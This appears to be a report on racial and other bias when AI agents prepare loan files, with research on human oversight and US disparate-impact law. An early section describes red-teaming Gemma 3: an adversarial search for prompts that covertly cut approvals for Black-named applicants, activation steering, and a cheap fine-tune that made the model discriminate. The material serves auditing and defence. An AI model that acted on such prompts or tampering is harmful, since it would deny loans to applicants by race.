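Morla and colleagues tested requests for more information directly by letting models ask for one more item before deciding. In lending, Claude Haiku's highest and lowest request rates across groups differed by 8 percentage points, which was well within the range of chance. But the test used only 12 loan profiles, so it could have missed a real difference. The names were also only labels on otherwise neutral files, whereas a real bank statement may contain dozens of names.

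### Hidden associations in a model that decides fairly

A model can treat two groups equally while its internal calculations distinguish between them. Tripathy and Buckmann found almost identical approval rates, then examined how Gemma 3 processed the applications. The model has 48 layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. For each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the White-named version of an application from those for the Black-named version, then averaged the differences over all the pairs. The average difference grew through most of the model and almost vanished in the last layer.

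They then tested whether the difference could affect decisions by adding a multiple of it to the model's calculations:

new numbers = original numbers + (strength × average difference)

In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma 3 approved 32 applications with White names. When the researchers shifted the model's middle-layer activations for these applications toward the average for Black names, at a strength of 40, nearly all the approvals became denials. The reverse shift, applied to denied applications with Black names, rarely produced approvals. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, shifting the activations had a stronger effect on applications with Black names.

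The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's normal calculations, so multiplying it by 40 was an extreme intervention. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race. These had much less effect, but they were also much smaller before being multiplied, which may partly explain the result. The experiment shows that the model retains information about race that can influence a decision if something amplifies it, but it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use.

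Instructions can have a similar effect. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for prompts that did not mention race but would make Gemma 3 approve fewer applicants with Black names. The most effective prompt told Gemma 3 to judge "social credibility" partly by the applicant's name and region. It then approved 37.6% of the White-named applicants and 10.0% of the Black-named ones. With a prompt about "professional pedigree", which did not mention names, it approved 15.6% of the White-named applicants and 7.8% of the Black-named ones.

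Under one prompt, which closely resembles a triage instruction, the model was to let familiar, stable-looking borrowers through and scrutinise any profile that seemed atypical. The approval rates were 19.6% for White names and 17.8% for Black names, a much smaller gap. These prompts came from a deliberate search for harmful ones, but a bank could innocently tell an agent to prioritise applicants who resemble its best customers.

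Equal approval rates are therefore limited evidence that a model will treat groups equally when a lender moves it from deciding loans to sorting them. They show how the model answers one question under one set of instructions, and sorting changes both the question and the instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran's results are more reassuring, because their models showed no reliable differences by name whether they rated, decided or ranked. Neither study tested an agent that sorts complete loan files under a lender's own instructions. The lender would have to run that test itself and repeat it after any further training, because even small changes can make a model discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma 3 do so by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar.

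### Dividing the work among several agents

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether splitting an assessment into stages dilutes bias, as a lender might hope. It used simulated patients who needed hospital beds. In one version, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed each patient, allocated the bed and checked its own decision. In the other, separate agents based on the same model handled the three tasks. The study paired each patient with another who had the same medical condition but differed in one personal attribute, such as nationality or religion.

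The twins received different outcomes in 6.9% of cases with the single call and 6.1% with separate agents, a difference that could easily be chance. Separate checking made unequal treatment easier to detect, because the single call's output was almost always internally consistent. But the benefit depended on the checking agents' capacity. When they had enough, 18.4% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed at every stage, compared with 43.8% when they could review only one case at a time.

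The overloaded agents were no worse at judging the cases they reviewed, but they reviewed only 65.6% of the biased cases instead of all of them. When Arslan put the riskiest decisions first in the queue, including those that ended in a refusal, that share rose to 91.7% with no extra capacity.

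## Whether human reviewers correct biased information from a model

The overloaded agents in Arslan's simulation let biased decisions through because they never opened some of the files. A busy underwriter can also skip files, or read a whole file without noticing anything wrong.

The mistakes a reviewer is likely to make depend on the upstream task. In extraction, she can show both forms of automation bias, by accepting a wrong figure or overlooking a missing one. In summarisation, the main risk is that she misses an omission. In the care records Rickman studied, for example, one model's summaries of women were vague but rarely false. In triage, she may accept an unjustified warning on one file and never see another at the bottom of the queue.

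*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, which leads people to follow algorithms too rarely. Either could harm applicants, since an underwriter might pass on an agent's bias or reject a fair assessment because of her own prejudice.

### Bankers and recruiters in Germany and Italy

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested both possibilities on professionals who make such decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 participants in 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

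To get applicants whose behaviour they already knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a lending game. Each player received a loan of 100 units (about €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The bankers later saw 12 pairs of these players and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew each player's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The recruiters chose whom to hire in the same way, but their pay depended on how well the people they chose had done the sums.

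About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two statistical models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" model ignored both. Participants knew which model they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The bias was also visible on the screen, where a woman might have two minus signs next to her gender.

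The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance.

The generic model still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged. According to the paper, the generic model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The main text of the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), instead describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men, and reports that male participants went from favouring women to being biased against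 them. In both accounts, the generic model moved choices toward men and increased discrimination against Italians.

The full report also gives some results for the bankers alone. Without AI, they did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, so a biased model could only introduce discrimination. They also earned nothing extra from having a model. Their chosen borrowers repaid about 109 units without AI, 110 with the generic model and 107 with the fair one. If the bankers had simply followed the grades, they would have received 120 with the generic model and 115 with the fair one.

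Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. In their account, people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more often when it agreed with them. The second claim is hard to establish, because someone who already prefers men will often agree with a model that favours men, even if they ignore it. In the researchers' analysis, personal preferences affected choices about equally whether people had the fair model, the generic model or no model. The biased grades seem to have influenced choices alongside people's preferences, without making those preferences stronger.

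In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. They were also more willing to rely on AI for analysing data than for guiding decisions. This is worrying for the upstream limit because extraction and summarisation look like data analysis. An underwriter who would question a recommendation might accept an extracted income figure without checking it.

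The experiment differs from real lending. Participants risked a few euros, and their choices predicted repayment no better than chance, so they may have had little skill to apply. A real underwriter must follow a credit policy and answer for the loans that go bad.

### Earlier experiments with loans and bail

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments on lending and bail in 2019. In the lending experiment, 732 people estimated the chance that real borrowers would default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They made better estimates when they saw an algorithm's prediction, but the algorithm alone was still more accurate than they were. Participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

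*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on this work, reports that risk scores made participants more risk-averse and added bias to their decisions. The evidence on race comes only from the bail decisions, because the Lending Club data did not record race. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people had without its help, participants moved about halfway toward its estimate if the defendant was Black, but only about an eighth of the way if the defendant was White. A lender could therefore get unequal decisions even with a model that treats groups equally, if its staff take the model's warnings more seriously for one group.

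### Following a biased hiring model

People followed a biased model much more closely in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected him had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other, revealing which group they favoured.

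Participants first chose job candidates without AI, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked résumés. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw biases that matched American stereotypes about race and status, such as a preference for White men for high-status jobs, and others saw the reverse.

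Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. With moderate bias, they followed the AI almost exactly. In high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time. With severe bias, participants favoured the AI's preferred group in 85% to 91% of decisions. They reproduced the bias in whichever direction it ran, resisting only a little when it was severe. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

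These figures look very different from the 55% in the European experiment, although the measures are not directly comparable. Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates equally qualified, so participants had no good reason to prefer one to another and lost nothing by letting the AI decide. The European participants could see differences in income and education, and many had strong views about what those differences meant. The American participants also had about a minute for each qualified résumé, and most were not professional recruiters.

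In lending, the closest equivalent to such a tie is an applicant who only just meets or misses the lender's standards. The underwriter could reasonably approve or reject the application, so a slightly less favorable memo may decide the outcome. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers who ran the hiring study, argues that requiring a human in the loop does not solve this problem. Their experiment supports this claim for close calls, but it provides less evidence about applicants with a clear advantage on paper.

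### When loan officers improve on the model

Field experiments at lenders are more encouraging. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The researchers varied how much the evaluators knew about each applicant and whether they could see the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of either alone.

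In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains that the gains came from fairly few cases. The algorithm was already accurate, and evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. They did best when they disagreed because its reasons seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case. Showing them those reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases.

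As a result, they turned away fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. Lu describes this as fairer because wrongful refusals harm applicants. The gap between groups may not have narrowed, however, since the additional qualified applicants they approved could all have come from the group that was already doing better.

In an experiment with a large Asian microloan company, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that gender bias fell and accuracy rose when evaluators had both plenty of information and an explanation from the machine. They attribute this to evaluators thinking harder about each case. This is the most direct evidence in the lending research described here that reviewers can reduce a group difference, though it concerns recommendations about the loan itself rather than files prepared by an agent.

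Loan officers can also find out information the model does not have. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) studies a small-business lender in China where an AI model writes a report on each applicant and recommends a decision. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the paper compares the actual profit with an estimate of what the lender would have made on the AI's terms.

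The officers' decisions were more profitable on average, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. Officers added more value when their notes recorded soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as the outlook for the business, family support, or the reason for a lawsuit or a sudden drop in cash flow. Each of these measures was associated with an extra profit of roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent.

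Other habits were associated with larger losses for the lender. Officers added less value when the borrower came from their home town or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These pressures were associated with a loss of about 0.6 to 1% of the amount lent. Signs of fatigue or distrust of the algorithm, such as asking for data it had already processed, were associated with losses of about 0.2 to 1.4%.

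Chen and colleagues did not measure discrimination, and they could not compare profits on applications that officers had refused. Still, their results suggest how an officer's conversation with an applicant could help or harm a disadvantaged group. The officer might learn that a bad year followed an illness, or might be lenient with someone from the officer's home area. If most officers come from the same few places, applicants from elsewhere will get less of this leniency.

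Other research on lending is also mixed. In a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, described by Chen and colleagues, some firms that sell on credit got more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations, and their credit risk fell more than other firms' did. But *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithms with human underwriters in a randomised experiment on car loans and found that the algorithms earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the underwriters' difficulty with complex numerical information and partly to their incentive to offer cheap loans to win business. Lenders might therefore do well to let staff question an agent's account of an applicant's circumstances but leave the arithmetic to software.

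### Why overrides can widen or narrow a gap

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The earlier triage formula assumed that reviewers override the agent only to restore misrouted files. In practice, they will also move files the agent sorted correctly, and which files they move matters more than how many.

Suppose an agent sends 30 of every 100 applicants from group A to the slow track, and 40 of every 100 from group B. The groups are equally creditworthy, and 10 of group B's 40 slow-track files should have gone to the fast track. The table shows how the outcome depends on which files reviewers move.

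| What reviewers move to the fast track | Files moved | Group A left on slow track | Group B left on slow track | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% of each group's files | 14 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 of the 10 misrouted files | 8 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 30% of group A's files and 10% of group B's | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 |

Reviewers who override the agent on 20% of the files from each group, without knowing which ones it got wrong, narrow the gap slightly. Those who look for real mistakes nearly close it with far fewer overrides. In the last row, reviewers give group A the benefit of the doubt more often, and the gap grows by half. They override almost as many files as in the second row, so a lender that tracked only the total number of overrides would not see the difference.

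The last row is an example of selective adherence, in which people follow a model's advice when it fits their stereotypes and question it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term in their research on public officials. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this research among several studies of people relying on AI more when it confirms what they already believe. Green and Chen's bail results fit this pattern, because participants accepted a high risk score more readily for Black defendants. The European results fit it less well, since participants' preferences mattered about as much without AI as with it.

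Evidence from American mortgage lending suggests that overrides may do limited harm where the rules are strict. Underwriters can depart from an automated recommendation, yet Bhutta and colleagues found only small unexplained racial gaps in denials. But those underwriters worked from files people had prepared, and the automated system applied standard guidelines to a fixed set of numbers. An agent's written account of an applicant gives a reviewer more to interpret.

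### Reading a summary

In all of these experiments, people could reject a recommendation, a grade or a score. An underwriter has nothing comparable to reject when a credit memo reports three missed payments but leaves out the hospital stay that caused them.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, evaluators caught mistakes when the algorithm's reasons did not make sense. She also loses this signal, because a language model that both chooses the facts for a memo and writes the assessment will usually produce a coherent account. The memo about the missed payments would look more suspicious if it mentioned the hospital but left it out of the assessment.

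Better agents could make reviewers less careful. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a person working with a very good system can produce worse results than one working with a weaker system that keeps them alert. Suppose an agent leaves something important out of 2% of its memos, and checking a memo against the documents takes 20 minutes. An underwriter who checked every memo would work for nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one omission. If the omission rate fell to 0.5%, she would need about 67 hours. She would probably stop checking long before then, but the remaining omissions could still mostly affect applicants from one group.

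A summary has one advantage over a recommendation in that the reader has to form her own view. An experienced underwriter who reads about three missed payments in a row may well ask what caused them. At the Chinese lender, officers could ask the applicant directly, and they wrote down explanations for lawsuits and cash-flow problems that summaries tend to leave out. If underwriters never speak to applicants, the lender has to rely on the underlying documents to contain such explanations and on someone to read them.

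A lender could test its own underwriters by planting errors in memos for test files. Some memos would state a wrong income, and others would omit a second income of the same size. The lender could measure how often underwriters catch each error, how often they open the documents, and whether either rate changes with the applicant's name. If underwriters caught most wrong figures but few omissions, the lender would know that they safeguard extraction reasonably well but summaries poorly.

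### Warnings and training

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to be aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives little reason to expect much from this alone. Its participants were warned more specifically that their model could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed that model as often as others followed the fair one. A warning also does not identify which of an underwriter's files contain wrong information.

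Wilson and colleagues tested something like the unconscious-bias training that many companies use. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, before reading the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first.

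Taking the test first changed how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant. The trend came from more selections of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but from fewer selections of Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The paper does not show that people who had taken the test were better at resisting a biased AI, which is what a lender would want from the training.

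### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Green and Chen had more success when they changed the order of work. One set of participants made their own estimate for each borrower, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.813, compared with 0.802 for people who saw the prediction from the start and 0.757 for people who never saw one. The algorithm alone scored 0.823. Part of the improvement came from better first estimates, because participants had learned from the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases.

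In the bail part, this order also reduced the racial difference in how strongly a high risk score influenced people, from 0.38 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the algorithm and 1 means adopting its estimate completely. This order did not make people fair in every respect, but none of the other methods Green and Chen tried worked as well.

A lender can copy this for triage with little extra work by having a reviewer assign some files to queues before seeing the agent's choices. For extraction, staff can type in a few fields from the documents without looking at the agent's figures. Summaries are harder, because an underwriter who reads all the documents first no longer needs a memo. If a memo halves the time she spends on a file, as one system did for corporate credit assessments, reading the documents first for one file in ten would give up about a tenth of the saving. The lender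 would learn what the memos leave out, but the check would protect only the applicants in the sample.

### Showing the documents and the reasons

Whether more information helps reviewers depends on the kind. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but improved when they got contextual information about the patient. In Lu and Zhang's loan experiment, evaluators did best when they had both a large amount of information and a machine explanation. Both results suggest that an underwriter needs the applicant's documents as well as the agent's account of them.

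Many products could link each sentence of a memo to the page it came from. The underwriter could then easily catch a wrong figure by opening the payslip in one click. Links would not help with an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. It would be more helpful to list what the memo did not use, such as regular deposits that the agent had not counted as income or a letter from the applicant that it had not cited. The underwriter would then have something specific to question.

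Giving reviewers the reasons for a triage decision might expose a contradiction, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, or it might make a bad decision sound sensible. The British benefits department described earlier does not tell staff that a model flagged the claim. That seems safer when the main risk is that the flag will make staff suspicious, but it also prevents them from noticing that the reasons for the flag are poor.

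### Feedback and pay

The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The recommendation is sensible, but the form of the feedback matters. When Green and Chen told participants after each case whether the borrower had defaulted, their estimates of the chance of default became less accurate. Many began to guess 0% or 100% after seeing only yes-or-no outcomes.

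Feedback on real loans is also slow and one-sided. An underwriter may learn a year later that someone she approved has defaulted, but she will never learn that someone she refused would have repaid. Over time, this could teach her to be strict with the applicants whose files look weak because an agent omitted something. Feedback about the file itself avoids both problems, because if an agent misread a payslip, the lender can tell her the same day, whether or not she approved the loan.

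Pay incentives can also have mixed effects. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its loan officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more value, and home-town ties and similar pressures did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage. Officers judged on default rates also get no credit for finding the missing income of an applicant who was about to be refused. A lender that wants underwriters to look for such mistakes would have to count the ones they find and give them time to open the documents.

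## How courts treat bias in a step before the final decision

If a rejected applicant sues, a lender that limits its AI agent to upstream tasks can argue that the agent made no decisions. Employers, landlords and software companies have made similar arguments in American courts for more than forty years. The argument worked for a company that sold a screening tool to landlords but failed for an employer that ran the biased step itself. Almost all the rulings come from hiring and housing, and no court appears to have ruled yet on a language model agent that prepared a loan file.

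### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact claims go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required new workers who wanted its better-paid jobs to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. Far fewer Black applicants could meet these requirements, and the company had not shown that the requirements predicted job performance. According to Education Week (1989), this was the first time the Court held that Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, protects minorities from practices with discriminatory effects, even if the effects are unintended.

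Judges now assess such a claim in three steps. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the steps for housing claims in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). First, the plaintiff has to show that a practice causes a disparity between groups. The defendant then has to show that it needs the practice for a substantial and legitimate purpose. If the defendant shows this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

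If an applicant sued over the triage agent in the earlier example, which sends group A to the fast track more often than group B, the lender might answer that the slow track catches fraud and missing documents. The applicant would then look for a fairer way to catch them. Language models may make this easier than usual, because a lender can change a model or an instruction cheaply. An instruction like the one that more than halved Llama 3.1's gap in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues would be a natural candidate if the agent still found the problem files.

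### A fair result did not excuse an unfair test

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency lost even though its final promotion results favoured Black candidates, the group that had complained. Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance gave employees seeking permanent supervisor jobs a written test in December 1978. According to the Court, Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had already done the job provisionally for almost two years. They failed the test, and the department stopped considering them.

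| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The department promoted 42% of the Black candidates who passed and 17% of the White candidates who passed. It argued that this "bottom line" was a defense to any complaint about the test. The pass rates come from a lawyer's statement at oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, and the promotion rates come from a Cato Institute account.

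Five of the nine justices disagreed. Title VII makes it unlawful to classify employees in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, and promoting eleven other Black employees did not help Winnie Teal. A fair bottom line therefore did not prevent the plaintiffs from making out a claim or give the department a defence. The department could still try to show that the test measured something the job required.

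In Emelianov and colleagues' example, a bank treats applicants unequally when it reviews their applications on paper, then makes up for it at the interview. If *Teal* applied to lending, the bank's balanced approvals would not protect it.

The ruling also matters because a disparity is easier to prove at the step that causes it. Courts often look for a gap of at least two or three standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce. The gap in pass rates in *Teal* was about 3.8 standard deviations. In the triage example, the gap is 10 points at the routing step but only 2.5 points in final approvals. If the observed rates matched those figures exactly, reaching two standard deviations would take about 150 applicants from each group at the routing step and about 2,750 from each group in final approvals. An applicant suing a small lender may be able to prove her case only if the court lets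 her challenge the routing on its own.

*Teal* fits some agent tasks better than others, because it concerned a test that eliminated anyone who failed. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented, suggested that an employer might still rely on its bottom-line results if it weighed the test score together with other factors. An agent that closes incomplete applications, or sends files to a queue that nobody reads, acts something like the Connecticut test, while a credit memo looks more like one factor among several.

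The court also did not endorse the way Connecticut balanced its numbers. According to the Cato Institute's account, race was "apparently" one of the factors the department used to choose among those who passed. In lending, using race this way would generally be disparate treatment.

### Naming the practice and showing that it caused the gap

Clara Watson's White supervisors at a Texas bank turned her down for four promotions. The bank had no formal criteria for promotion and relied on the supervisors' judgment. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims over subjective decisions as well as objective requirements such as tests and diplomas. A lender therefore can't escape such a claim merely because its underwriters use discretion. But four justices added that a plaintiff has to isolate the specific practice responsible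 for the disparity.

A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*. Workers at two Alaskan salmon canneries said that hiring and promotion policies kept Filipinos and Alaska Natives in low-paid unskilled jobs while White workers held the skilled ones. The imbalance was plain, but the Court required the workers to show which policy had caused it. Education Week reported that the decision severely scaled back the rights minority workers had won in *Griggs*.

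In 1991, Congress reversed part of *Wards Cove* for employment, putting the burden of justifying a practice back on the employer. Plaintiffs must still identify the practice unless they can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Neither the Fair Housing Act nor ECOA contains this exception.

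In housing, the leading case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which concerned where Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The Supreme Court confirmed, 5–4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also described a "robust causality requirement" and warned that causation may be hard to establish because so many factors go into housing decisions.

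Appeals courts disagree about how much this added. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, does not treat it as a new rule, though it still requires a direct link between the practice and the harm. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, considers it more demanding than the federal housing regulation. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, requires evidence that the challenged policy, and no other factor, caused the disproportionate effect. The same evidence about a mortgage lender's AI agent might therefore be enough for a judge in New York but not for one in Dallas.

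Proving that an agent caused a disparity is partly a matter of calculating how much of the disparity it caused. Suppose a lender approves 70% of group A and 62% of group B, and the agent's unequal routing accounts for 2.5 points of the 8-point gap. An applicant who challenges the routing has to separate those 2.5 points from the 5.5 that would exist without it. She could compare approvals before and after the lender introduced the agent, or compare branches that use it with branches that don't. Either comparison requires the lender's records, and if nobody recorded which queue each file was sent to, a real disparity may be impossible to prove.

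### Whether an agent's summary is a separate practice

Triage fits the requirement most easily, because the lender can describe the rule and count its results. Extraction also produces countable errors. A summary is harder to fit, because the underwriter reads it along with a credit report, a score and perhaps the documents themselves, and nothing in the file shows which sentence influenced her.

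Still, an applicant could argue that the memo-writing system is one practice because the lender uses the same model and instructions for every file. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) supports this argument. The Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a group, largely because thousands of local managers had used their own discretion in making the pay and promotion decisions. By contrast, it said, people could sue together over a biased test that an employer gave to every applicant. Loan processors who each write memos in their own way resemble the managers, while an agent that writes all the memos is closer to the test. Replacing the processors with an agent may therefore make a lender's preparatory work easier to challenge in court, even if the memos become fairer.

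The practice must also be general. The Second Circuit refused to treat one employee's failure to follow written procedures as a policy that could support a disparate impact claim. By the same reasoning, one memo that omits a hospital stay would not support a claim, but evidence that the agent regularly omits illnesses might, if the omissions hurt one group more than others. Disparate impact law does not cover the arbitrary wording that Nghiem and colleagues found, because that wording did not consistently hurt any group.

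An applicant who could not isolate the memo might challenge the lender's whole underwriting process instead. The 1991 exception could allow this in an employment case, but she would have no such provision to cite in a credit case. The lender would also find it easier to justify the whole process than to explain why it needed a memo-writing agent that left out second incomes.

If a lender has kept the model, instructions and documents, an agent can write last year's memo again with a different name on the file. This gives a plaintiff a test for bias that isn't possible with a human loan processor. An applicant's lawyers could ask a court to order access for this test, although a vendor may have withdrawn the model by then.

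### When a biased subordinate influences an unbiased decision-maker

Employment lawyers use the term "cat's paw liability" when bias passes through an innocent decision-maker. The term comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull roasting chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat burns its paw while the monkey eats the chestnuts.

The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One of them made false complaints about him. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share their resentment, believed the complaints and fired him. The hospital argued that the supervisor's bias did not cause the dismissal because the vice president had used her own independent judgment.

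The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable. As the Second Circuit summarises the ruling, the biased person's contribution does not automatically become too remote because the decision-maker used her own judgment. Even after an independent investigation, the biased report can remain a cause of the dismissal if the investigator takes it into account, unless she determines that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation.

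This standard is hard for a human reviewer to meet. An underwriter who reads a memo, finds it sensible and refuses the loan has exercised judgment but has also relied on the memo. Under the reasoning in *Staub*, the memo's bias would still count as a cause of the refusal unless she found enough reason to refuse in information the memo had not distorted. The experiments on human review suggest that reviewers will often fail to do this, especially if the memo has left something out.

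*Staub* is difficult to apply to a language model because the supervisor in that case acted out of hostility and wanted Staub to lose his job. A model that describes one applicant's finances less favourably than another's has no such purpose that the law could attribute to the lender. Comparing memos on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name can show that the name changed the memo, but not that anyone at the lender wanted it to. Proof that the lender knew about the effect may not be enough either, because in the Ninth Circuit a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment must show more than that the defendant knew its policy would hurt a protected group.

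Cat's paw liability fits better when a prejudiced person acted earlier in the process. If a loan officer describes an applicant as "demanding" because of her race, and the agent repeats the word in a memo to the underwriter, the agent has only passed on the officer's bias. That person could also be a vendor who deliberately built bias into the agent. Without such a person, an applicant would have to argue that the lender treated her differently because of race by using a system whose output depended on her name, regardless of anyone's intent. Judges have little precedent for deciding whether that is disparate treatment.

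### Workday and the meaning of "participating"

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) notes that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

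Workday replied that it only sells software. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of one. "Agent" here means a person or company that acts for another, not a language model agent. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday by using its tools to recommend some candidates and reject others.

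Judge Lin distinguished Workday's tools, which allegedly participated in hiring decisions, from a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the program would not be participating in the decision. By this test, an agent that copies dates from a payslip into a form is close to the spreadsheet, while one that chooses which facts an underwriter will read is closer to Workday's tools.

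She also described a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would have no intent to discriminate, and if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. He may try to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

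A year later, in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty so they could join the age claim. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares skills extracted from a job posting and an applicant's materials, then gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, apparently because its system could not reject people unless the employer was involved in some way. Judge Lin answered that a tool can participate in a decision without making it, and that a "low" grade could count as the denial of a recommendation.

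She treated the scoring, sorting, ranking and screening as one "unified policy", even though employers gave the results different weight. The alleged injury was that older applicants had to compete on unequal footing. People can seek an order stopping such a practice without proving that they would have got the job, though their qualifications may matter if they want damages. If an agent sends a loan applicant to a slow queue, she would want to make the same argument, because she may never be able to prove that the fast queue would have led to a loan.

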